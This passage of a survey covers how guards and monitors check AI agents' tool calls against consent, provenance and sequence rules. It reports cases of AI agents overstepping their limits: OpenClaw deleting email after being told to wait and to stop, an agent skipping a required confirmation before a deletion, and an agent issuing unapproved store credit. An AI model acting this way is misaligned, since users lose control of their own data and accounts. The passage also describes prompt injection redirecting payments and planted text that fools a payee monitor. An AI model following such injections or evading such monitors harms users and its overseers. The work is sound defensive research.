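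The guard can then check consent one action at a time, because each approval covers only the call shown in the prompt. If the shop's customer had to press a button beside the words "Refund $40 to your card", the guard would not need the chat to find out what was proposed, how the customer replied or how much the refund was. But the customer has to be the one who approves it, because a supervisor may know that the shop permits the refund without knowing whether the customer wants it.

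The main drawback of permission prompts is that people stop reading them. This approval fatigue is hard to measure from approval rates alone, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to consider some requests carefully.

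Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers had refused.

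The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate stayed flat as prompts accumulated.

This is good evidence that routine prompts provide weak protection, though the gap may be smaller for developers whose own work is at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the 89% mostly measures whether auto mode recognises danger. It is weak evidence about the harder cases from March, in which the classifier detected the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it.

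Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

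Frequent prompts also push users towards granting permission in advance. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. After that click, a later command runs because of that earlier decision, and whether the user would still agree to it depends on the conversation's history.

The severity of the fatigue depends on who answers the prompts and how often. A shop's customer might see one refund prompt a year and read it carefully, but an employee who approves several hundred refunds a day is in much the same position as the testers.

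### Instructions to wait

Users can also withhold consent in advance. An instruction such as "do nothing until I say so" makes every later mutating call a violation, even a routine one, until the user lifts it. The guard has to retain the instruction for as long as it applies, which may be much longer than the time between an agent's offer and the user's approval.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described a failure of this kind in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she added "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw began deleting email anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*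 (2026), an incident summary written by an AI system, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can receive only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so when a long session fills the window, the agent's software compresses the earlier material. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the instruction disappeared in the process. Fortune (2026) reports that she called moving from the test inbox to the real one a "rookie mistake".

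This explanation is Yue's own and may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She had not worked out whether she had missed one. Losing an old instruction also does not explain why OpenClaw continued after she sent new ones. Her screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 pm, and that the agent issued further commands in between.

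An agent can also disregard a confirmation rule that is still in its context. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 402 OpenClaw skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. Under ordinary requests, 120 of the skills led to violations of their own written safety rules, which covered more than confirmation. In one of the clearest examples, a skill for managing documents required explicit confirmation for deletions "in interactive mode". The agent decided that this condition did not apply to an autonomous agent and deleted the user's document without asking.

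The researchers found such violations by examining the trace. For a deletion rule, they looked for a path from the user's request to a destructive action with no confirmation step in between. A guard could apply the same test before the action runs, as long as it keeps its own record of the user's instructions. If it instead receives the agent's compacted conversation, it will lose an instruction whenever the agent does.

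Users can store permanent rules for Claude Code outside the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent and the classifier both read a project file called CLAUDE.md, so a rule such as "never force push" reaches both. An organisation can also deny an action in its managed settings, which blocks it before the classifier runs. Users cannot override this denial.

A temporary instruction in a chat is harder to handle because the system has to recognise it, store it and later recognise the message that lifts it. If Yue had replied "go ahead with the newsletters", the agent would have had permission to delete only those emails, so the stored instruction would need to specify its scope as precisely as a record of consent does.

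## What was disclosed earlier and where a value came from

Some facts in a customer's earlier messages change what the agent may do, but a guard that receives only the current call does not have them. It also cannot trace values that came from tools. A transfer call looks the same whether the account number came from the bank's own records or a stranger's email.

### Facts that change what is allowed

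*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested shop agents against simulated customers who try to talk them into actions the policy forbids. One defence was a hand-written version of IBM's ToolGuard. Its rules check a tool call against the database and the results of earlier lookups, but don't use the dialogue. In a trial before the main tests, the rules blocked 21 of 23 cases that broke the policy and allowed all 27 legitimate calls that reached them.

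In one of the two missed cases, the agent proposes to send a password reset link to an email address the shop has already verified for this customer. The policy normally allows this, but the customer has said she lost access to that inbox. The policy then requires the agent to open a recovery ticket, which goes through manual verification.

`send_password_reset_link` takes two arguments, a user ID and an email address, and both are correct here. The tool's code only checks that the user exists. If someone else now controls the inbox, they will receive the link.

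The other missed case is a refund that lets the customer keep the item. The policy allows this only if a claim review has approved it, and the shop records the approval as an entry on the customer's profile. Here the entry exists and matches the call in every field, because the test reuses data from a legitimate task. Hashemi Rad and colleagues argue that only the dialogue shows whether a customer is asking for the approved outcome or just wants a refund without returning the item.

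This second example is weaker. If the shop has approved exactly this refund, it isn't obvious why how the customer asked for it should make the call a violation. The lost inbox is a cleaner case because the customer's statement changes which procedure applies.

The two misses are also weak evidence of how often such disclosures matter in practice, because the researchers chose the 23 cases. The customer's reason for cancelling a flight, in the airline policy described earlier, is another fact of this kind.

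### Claims and choices

A guard that reads the dialogue has to decide which of the customer's statements to trust. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang and colleagues tell their checker, a language model, to accept facts and eligibility only when a tool result confirms them, but to accept choices and consent from the customer's own messages. Customers know what they want, but they can be mistaken or dishonest about whether they qualify for it.

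In one TACT-Bench case, a customer asks for loyalty points from a receipt that isn't hers. The shop's records show a payment card and phone number that don't match her account. A language-model checker blocked the call because the agent had not looked up who owned the receipt, and it sent the agent a message that the customer's word was not enough. The hand-written rules also blocked the call, using only the database.

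Many requests combine a claim with a choice. A customer returning a gift may prefer the refund on a gift card so that the friend who bought the gift doesn't see the refund on a card statement. The customer can choose this, but the gift card must already be on the account. In the matching attack, the customer asks for a new store credit to be sent to a new email address and insists that a supervisor approved the credit.

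Hashemi Rad and colleagues print a session in which an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, which is no longer a current model, gave in to this request. The agent checked the account and correctly told the customer that it showed no approval. It then decided to try issuing the credit anyway, assuming the system would reject an unapproved one. That assumption is risky in this benchmark because the tools can perform sensitive operations and the agent is responsible for checking authorization first.

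Kang and colleagues' rule needs an exception for the lost inbox. The customer's statement is a factual claim that the shop has no tool to confirm, so a checker that followed the rule literally would ignore it and allow the reset link.

A sensible refinement is to require confirmation only for claims that would make more actions permissible, because a dishonest customer gains from those. The guard can act immediately on a claim that rules an action out. If the customer is wrong about the inbox, for example, she only has to go through a slower recovery process.

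Some claims that would allow the customer to do more still can't be checked with any tool, such as illness as the reason for cancelling a flight. The company has to decide whether to accept the customer's word, ask for a document or send the case to a person. A guard can enforce that decision once the policy states it, but it can't determine the right decision from the trace.

A checker can also require too much confirmation. In one legitimate TACT-Bench task, the shop had approved a refund without a return. The agent authenticated the customer, found the approval on the profile, read back the details and got an explicit yes. The checker accepted that the approval existed but blocked the refund three times because it found no separate evidence of a completed claim review. Under the shop's policy, the approval entry is the record of a completed review. The agent eventually handed the customer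 to a human without issuing the refund.

This error suggests that the instruction "confirmed by a tool result" is too vague. It also needs to specify which record confirms which fact.

### Where an account number came from

The provenance of a value in a tool call is its origin. Kekatos and colleagues illustrate why provenance matters with two banking sessions from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark described earlier. In both sessions, the agent calls `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`, in that order.

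In the legitimate session, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier. The transaction lookup returns the supplier's account number from a past payment, and the agent pays that account. In the attacked session, the inbox contains an email with an attacker's instruction. The lookup returns the same transaction history, but the agent pays an account number that appears only in the email.

The two transfers have different account numbers, but a number alone doesn't indicate whether the user has dealt with its owner before. A list of approved payees would be enough for a single bank customer, but someone would have to maintain it. Kekatos and colleagues' monitor builds such a list from the session's history.

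Their rule allows a transfer only if the payee appeared earlier in the session as a sender or recipient in account data. In symbols:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

Here □ means "always", ∀p means "for every payee p", the arrow means "only if", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The monitor raises an alarm when the agent makes a transfer to p and known_payee(p) has never been true.

A small program identifies known payees by searching the earlier messages for account numbers that follow a field name such as "recipient" or "sender". It doesn't count an account number in an ordinary sentence. A similar rule for office work allows the agent to email an address only if an earlier tool result listed it in a directory field, for example as a meeting participant.

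The comparison is with general rules that flag any transfer, outgoing message or outgoing file that wasn't approved earlier. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so those rules flag every such action.

| Setting | Rule fires on | Successful attacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any unapproved transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Banking | Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
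| Office work | Anything sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office work | Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, the provenance rule removed almost half of the false alarms but lowered detection by about nine percentage points. Some of the lost detections may have been accidental. A run counts as detected if the rule fires anywhere in it, so a run also counts when the general rule flags a transfer that the user wanted.

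These figures come from recordings of GPT-4o, an old model, and the legitimate samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval for the 24.0% rate runs from 11.5% to 43.4% and overlaps the interval for the general rule.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore also pooled the legitimate runs of all the models in AgentDojo's published recordings. The payee rule removed the alarm from 75 of 700 banking runs, and the recipient rule removed it from 37 of 1,376 office runs. These are reductions of about 11 and 3 percentage points, smaller than the 20 and 4 points for GPT-4o. Both reductions are highly statistically significant, but their size is more informative than the significance test, because the provenance rules can only remove alarms that the general rules raise and could not have added any.

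Even the improved banking rule raises too many false alarms to block payments automatically. If one session in a hundred contained a successful attack, about 97% of the rule's alarms would be false. It also flags the first payment to a genuine new supplier, because that account is not yet in the user's records. Kekatos and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm each new payee, which would replace some of those false alarms with a single question.

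### History that an attacker can write

False entries in a session's history can mislead a monitor that relies on it. Kekatos and colleagues raise this objection to their own rule and test it. An agent's trace includes emails, web pages and other text from outsiders, and the program that builds the list of known payees reads some of that text.

Researchers added one line of text naming the attacker's account or address to each attacked run that the provenance rules had flagged, 403 in banking and 203 in office work. When the line resembled an entry in an account record or directory, the monitor reclassified the attacker as known in 94.0% of the banking runs and 99.0% of the office runs, and the alarm disappeared in all of those runs. When the line mentioned the attacker in ordinary prose, no alarm changed.

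The researchers didn't rerun the agents, so the added text caused errors only in the monitor. The monitor had used a line's format, which anyone can copy, as evidence of where the line came from.

Accepting only text that arrives as a tool result doesn't help, because planted text can appear in a tool result too. The office rule already had that restriction. Kekatos and colleagues instead accept a value only if it is in the response to a lookup that the agent made. In their tests, the added line wasn't in the response to any such lookup, so the monitor ignored it.

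This change cut the share of reversed alarms from 94.0% and 99.0% to zero and left the detection and benign firing rates unchanged.

The original rule and the stricter one give identical results on the unmodified recordings, so a developer who tested only on those would have no reason to prefer the stricter rule, even though it is safer.

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter rule doesn't protect against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. They also acknowledge that their result of zero applies only to the kind of planted text they tested.

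The rule's strength also depends heavily on which tools count as lookups. A genuine call to `read_inbox` returns whatever outsiders have sent, so if the monitor accepted payees from that response, a misleading email could still add one to the list. The rule is much stronger if the monitor accepts payees only from the bank's transaction records.

Even then, "known" means only that an account has appeared in those records, not that the user wants to pay it. Kekatos and colleagues propose two further conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, and an approval must specify the exact payee and amount. They could not test either condition because the recordings lack the necessary information.

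### Labels that travel with the data

Kekatos and colleagues' monitor infers a value's origin afterwards by matching text in a recording. Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, labels the value with its origin when it enters the system and keeps the label attached. A check just before a tool call can then read the label without searching the conversation.

Microsoft describes two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as, for example, trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, such as everyone or a list of named people. When the agent derives something new from labelled data, the labels carry over to the result.

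The labels support several policies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines one that allows a call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Another allows the agent to send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies labels to individual values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

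1. One language model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It does not read untrusted data.
2. A second model reads material such as emails and extracts the values that the plan needs. This model cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan. It stores each value with a record of its sources and of who may read it.
4. When the plan reaches a tool call, a policy function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

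In the attacked banking session, the account number would carry a label that traces it to the email. A policy that requires a trusted payee would block the transfer. Making the email look like a bank record would not help the attacker, because the label depends on where the text came from, not its format.

The label also has to carry over to anything derived from the value. In *CaMeLoT*, a value derived from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. In *SPA* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, a summary of an untrusted email, for example, is also untrusted. Otherwise an agent could turn an attacker's text into trusted data by rewording it. SPA rejects a call if even one argument is insufficiently trusted.

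FIDES, from Microsoft, tracks labels through an agent's messages and tool calls and hides selected data from the planning model. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), agents using FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks and were modestly less useful than unprotected agents. Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

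The main drawback of labels is over-blocking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a language model processes its context as one stream of text, which may combine many sources. A cautious system has to assume every source influenced the output, so a single untrusted email can make everything the model produces afterwards untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES reduce this problem by keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

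Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, and another 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. The planning model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger current model would probably write better plans. Better plans wouldn't necessarily prevent the blocks, since a user may want the agent to act on something in an email.

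A more precise approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary labels "label creep" and reports that its method removed more of them than any of the seven alternatives it tested. A policy that blocked consequential calls with an untrusted label still stopped all 34 attack calls in the test, where the agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model.

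Someone also has to supply accurate labels. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing systems often rely on manual labelling, which is costly, or infer labels from where the data came from. It proposes that tool providers attach labels to their output, which works only if the developer trusts the provider. One label for a whole tool result may also be too coarse. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event, whose description is trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if someone else did.

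Labels describe data, so they are a poor fit for rules about events. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. For each rule, they also wrote an unsafe plan that broke it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only one of the seven plans, which used an untrusted network address. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the result illustrates the limit but doesn't measure how often it matters.

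Labels can't catch the lost inbox case for the same reason. The email address comes from the shop's own records, so it is labeled trusted, and the customer's statement doesn't change where the address came from. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that keeps a log of events alongside the labels, with rules that can require that a particular event has or has not happened. Such a rule could block the reset link, but only if something first records the customer's statement as an event in the log.

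## Sequences of calls that are harmless one by one

Consent, disclosures and provenance affect whether a single call complies with the policy, but other rules restrict what several calls do together. A trace can break one of these rules even when every call in it passes its own check, and there may be no single call at fault.

### Combination, accumulation and order

An office agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email people outside the company. If it reads the file first, the email may contain the file's contents. To catch this, a guard has to remember that the agent read the file.

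Harm can also accumulate. Suppose a shop allows refunds of up to $50 each and up to $100 per customer per day, and an agent issues one customer three $40 refunds in one day. Each is under the $50 limit, but the third brings the total to $120. Only a guard that keeps a running total can stop the third refund.

Some limits apply to a rolling period, so the guard also needs the time of each event. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent operate a device at most twice in any six hours. Commands at hours 0, 2 and 5 break the rule at the third command, but commands at hours 30, 33 and 40 comply. They wrote the log of these commands themselves because the benchmark recordings contain no timestamps.

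In other cases the order of the calls matters. An agent that backs up a database and then deletes the old records leaves a copy of them. If it deletes the records first, the backup doesn't contain them, even though the agent made the same two calls.

These forms overlap. A good rule about opening a confidential file and sending outside email also considers their order, because an agent that sends the email before opening the file can't leak the file in that email. Even this rule is approximate, since a later email may have nothing to do with the file. A record of events shows only that the agent had the opportunity to leak the file, but the information-flow labels described earlier can help determine whether the email's text came from it.

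Attackers can exploit sequences of individually harmless calls. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) report an average success rate of 91.2% for such attacks against eight agents, which ran on GPT-4.1 and other models that are no longer current.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms had this problem long before AI agents. An analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned this principle into a rule that a computer can enforce. They group all files about one company into a dataset and put the datasets of competing companies into the same conflict-of-interest class. New analysts may open any dataset. After that, they may open a file only if it concerns a company they have already read about, or if they have read nothing from its conflict-of-interest class.

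Suppose the system holds files on one bank and two oil companies, A and B. An analyst who reads a file on Oil Company A may still read the bank's files, but not Oil Company B's. For an analyst who starts with Oil Company B, the restriction is reversed. To apply the rule, the system records every access in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file.

Brewer and Nash compare their Chinese Wall policy with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme in which labels on users and files determine access. Suppose one analyst falls ill and a manager wants another to take over a client. The labels don't record which competitors the second analyst has already read about, so the system can't determine whether the change is safe. A guardrail that checks one action at a time also lacks a record of what came before.

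Two users can also cause a leak together. Suppose one analyst can read files on Oil Company A, another can read files on Oil Company B, and both can use the bank's files. If the first analyst copies information about Oil Company A into a bank file, the second can read it there, even though both followed the reading rule.

Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that users may write to one company's dataset only if they cannot read confidential information about any other company. The rule prevents the leak but is very strict. An analyst who has read confidential files on both the bank and an oil company can no longer write to either dataset.

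### History-based access control

Researchers later applied the same idea to programs. Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998), in *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, kept a selective history of each program's access requests and used it to decide what the program was allowed to do next. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, made a program's rights depend on all the code that had run before.

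When a program requests a sensitive operation, a security check in Java and Microsoft's .NET called stack inspection checks the rights of only the functions still in progress. This is a weakness because if function A calls B, B finishes, and A then calls C, the check ignores B.

A function that has finished may still have affected what happens next. In an example from Abadi and Fournet, a trusted library runs a function `m` and then deletes the file named in a variable `s`. An untrusted `m` could change `s` and so choose which file the library deletes. Stack inspection allows the deletion because the library has the right to delete files and `m` has already finished.

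Abadi and Fournet's alternative works like this:

1. The system gives each piece of code a fixed set of rights, based for example on where the code came from.
2. It keeps a set of current rights in an ordinary variable.
3. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system removes from the current rights any right that this code lacks.
4. A sensitive operation goes ahead only if the current rights include it.
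5. A piece of code can explicitly restore rights, but only those in its own fixed set.

Running an untrusted `m` removes the right to delete files, so the library's deletion fails. The variable contains all the information this rule requires, so the system doesn't need a list of everything that has run.

History-based access control is safe but may stop authorised code from running (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007). One brief call to an untrusted function restricts everything that follows, even if the function did nothing wrong. Trusted code can restore the lost rights, but its programmer then has to judge whether that is safe. A guard that stopped an agent from sending email after it had read any web page would likewise block harmless emails.

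### Five rules on recorded agents

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well a few general rules detect harmful sequences in recorded agent sessions. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking
- removing a protection, such as disabling an alarm
- moving money
- sending data out
- operating a device or changing its settings.

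Their program assigns tools to these classes by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names. It identifies approvals the same way.

| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 70.1% (1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks) | 29.3% (36 of 123) |
| STAC | 71.8% (347 of 483 chains) | None in the set |
| R-Judge | 23.6% (71 of 301) | 16.3% (44 of 270) |

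The detection rates for AgentDojo and STAC provide almost no evidence about whether reading the history helps, even though they look respectable. AgentDojo's users can never approve anything, so the rules flag every risky action there. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky words would produce the same results without any history.

In AgentDojo's banking environment, where both attackers and ordinary users move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of legitimate runs. In its travel booking environment, where few tools send money or data, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of legitimate runs. The rates mostly reflect how often each environment involves a risky type of action.

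STAC is similar, since only six of its 483 chains contain a call that the program recognised as an approval. In one of them, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` before deleting something. Here the history made the verdict worse, because the rule accepted the agent's own tool call as approval and raised no alarm, although every STAC chain is an attack.

Detection is low on R-Judge for a different reason. Most of its unsafe records involve harmful content, such as misinformation or private details in a message, which the tool names don't reveal. The rules flagged unsafe records only slightly more often than safe ones.

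### When the alarms came

A guard can prevent harm only if its alarm comes in time. Kekatos and colleagues recorded when the first alarm came in each attack:

| First alarm | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| At that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

An alarm raised at the harmful call is early enough to stop it if the guard runs before the tool does, but not if a monitor only reads the logs afterwards. Among the AgentDojo attacks with an earlier alarm, the median alarm came one tool call before the harmful one.

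STAC has few early alarms because each chain consists of ordinary-looking calls until the last one. In AgentDojo, the rules flag any risky type of action, so an early alarm may have come from something the user wanted, such as an email the agent sent before the attack took effect. Stopping the agent there would have prevented the attack, but only by interrupting legitimate work.

### Predicting a violation with SafetyDrift

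The five rules are triggered by a risky action. The system in *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, March 2026) instead estimates how likely a run is to end in a violation within the next few steps.

SafetyDrift summarises the trace with three values: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules convert these values into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The data and tool values never fall during a run, so each records the highest level reached so far.

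Suppose an agent has to summarise customer feedback for a team. Reading customers' emails raises the run's status to mild, because the emails contain sensitive data. Saving notes to a file leaves it at mild. If the agent then emails the summary through an external service, the status changes to violated, because the agent has both accessed sensitive data and used the network irreversibly.

The prediction uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next level depends only on the current level. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these probabilities from 285 recorded runs. Across all tasks, a run at the mild level has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of becoming elevated and a 13% chance of becoming a violation. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

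0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

where 0.07 is the chance that an elevated run becomes a violation at the next step. Continuing the calculation gives about 46% within five steps.

A critical run has about a 30% chance of a violation within five steps, which is lower than the chance for a mild run. This happens because the figures mix different kinds of task. Mild runs are mostly research and communication tasks, which usually end with the agent sending something. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate model for each kind of task. In research and communication, a mild run has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the chance is below 5% whatever the run's level.

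The monitor raises an alarm when this probability exceeds a threshold. On 72 test runs, it detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). Its alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step alone detected 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Giving that model the three most recent actions raised both rates, to 57.9% and 47.1%.

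SafetyDrift's results are much less persuasive given how the violations were distributed:

| Type of task | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every research, communication and data-handling run before it started would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The test set kept roughly the same proportions, so the rule should catch about 36 violations there and flag about four safe runs, the same numbers as the monitor. These results therefore don't establish that following the agent's steps works better than knowing the type of task.

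The definition of a violation is also crude, because it counts any email sent after the agent has read sensitive data, even if the agent first removed that data from the message. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. Their result that every agent eventually violates safety if it runs forever depends on the same definition, and in practice agents stop when they finish their tasks.

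### Scoring the stages of an attack with ChainWatch

In *ChainWatch* (July 2026), Narayan, Jyoti and Singh propose a system that looks for the typical stages of an attack. They have not built or tested it, so it has no measured detection rate.

ChainWatch would sit between an agent and servers that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. It would process each call in three steps:

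1. A program converts the call and its result into 20 numbers. They describe, for example, whether the call reads or writes, how sensitive its arguments are, and whether the result contains suspicious instructions.
2. A hidden Markov model uses these numbers to assign the call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems) or exfiltration (taking data out). "Hidden" means that the model infers the stage from the numbers, because no one can observe it directly.
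3. Five rules examine the stages of the last ten calls. Two of the rules block the pending call, and the other three produce warnings for a person to review.

Narayan and colleagues chose a window of ten calls because the attacks they reviewed took four to seven. The rules could miss a sequence spread over more than ten calls, since the earliest calls would no longer be in the window.

The ChainWatch evaluation traced five published attacks through the design on paper. In one, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money. ChainWatch would warn at the third call and block the fourth. But paying a new plumber might require the same four calls, so the result doesn't show whether ChainWatch could distinguish fraud from an ordinary payment.

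In another of the five cases, the only rule that fires reacts to a sudden jump between stages. Narayan and colleagues report a critical alert, but their design assigns this rule only a warning, so the harmful call would go ahead. They acknowledge that the model's probabilities and thresholds need real data, and that a rule about using several servers could flag legitimate business tasks.

### How trained detectors fare outside their tests

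In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) evaluated several detectors that score recorded sequences. Their main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

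A detector that used tool counts and general features of each run, such as its length, reached an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent recordings. At the chosen threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacked runs and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the others. If 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. A neural network that read the tool calls in order did better, but about three quarters of its alarms would still be false.

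SafetyDrift's test set has a similar problem, because more than half of its runs contain violations. If only 2% of runs did and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

New tools were also a problem. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the neural network's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and it ranked runs less accurately than a simpler detector that never used the names. Hiding some names at random during training largely fixed this problem, keeping the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

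That fix did not make the detectors work on another benchmark. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.473 and 0.520 on AgentDojo, no better than guessing. Some had learned accidental features of the data. For example, the text "2026" appeared in about 74% of AgentDrift's benign training runs but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark, had an AUROC of at least 0.93 on AgentDojo. It receives the user's request as well as the agent's actions. But at a 2% attack rate, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct with Llama 3.3, and about 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

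### Sequences that cross sessions or agents

All the monitors described so far read one session at a time. If the customer in the refund example receives each $40 refund in a separate session, a total that resets each session never exceeds $40. The shop has to store the total with the customer's account to enforce its daily limit.

Brewer and Nash anticipated this problem. They insist that their access table record access by human user, not by the combination of a user and a running program. Otherwise an analyst could read about two competing companies by using a different program for each.

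Dividing the work among several agents can have the same effect as dividing it among sessions. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and saves a summary in a shared folder, and another agent emails the summary to a supplier. Neither agent's trace contains both the confidential file and the email.

Abadi and Fournet designed a partial solution for threads, the parts of a program that run in parallel. A new thread starts with the current rights of the thread that created it. When two threads join, the result keeps only the rights that both still have. If the same rules applied to agents, a helper would inherit its manager's restrictions, and the manager would take on any restrictions the helper had acquired. These rules don't cover agents that exchange information only through a shared folder. Brewer and Nash's writing rule would stop some leaks through the folder, but it would also block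 a lot of ordinary work.

A monitor that covers several agents also has more chances to raise a false alarm. In the multi-agent recordings used for *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a run averages about 15 calls, so the guard reviews each flagged call a second time before the flag counts.

A monitor could instead read the records of all sessions together. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this with a benchmark of 54 scenarios, of which 26 are attacks and 28 are sets of harmless sessions. In the second of the benchmark's two versions, a language model reworded many of the attackers' messages so that individual sessions looked more innocent. In 12 of that version's attacks, no single session breaks a rule.

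A language model that judged each session separately detected all 26 attacks in the first version but only about half in the second. Another reader, which received every message from all the sessions in a scenario in chronological order, also lost about half of its detections. It missed these attacks even though the longest scenario fit well within the model's context window.

A third reader ranked the messages as they arrived and kept only the 50 fragments that seemed most relevant. It was the only reader whose detection rate held up on both versions, which suggests that a short, well-chosen memory can work better than a complete log. Azarafrooz works for a security company, and the tests used only Claude models with unrefined prompts. Each version had only 26 attacks, so the results give a first indication of which design works, but the detection rates are not reliable.

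A memory that spans sessions also depends on identifying the people involved. Brewer and Nash's table has one row for each user, but a customer with two accounts would have two rows, each with its own $100 refund limit. If several employees use an agent through one shared login, the monitor combines their actions, so one employee's access to a confidential file could block another's unrelated email.

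## Turning a conversation into events a monitor can check

A rule checker based on formal logic applies its rules to a list of events, such as "approval" or "refund", so another program first has to identify those events in the conversation's messages and tool calls. Researchers call this step grounding. In ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues use the term for working out which of a rule's conditions are true at each event.

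A grounding error leads to a wrong verdict even when the logic is correct. If the program misses a customer's confirmation, a rule that requires it will block a legitimate refund. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal guarantee that no forbidden action can run, provided the facts supplied to its checker describe the events accurately.

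### From four calls to two events

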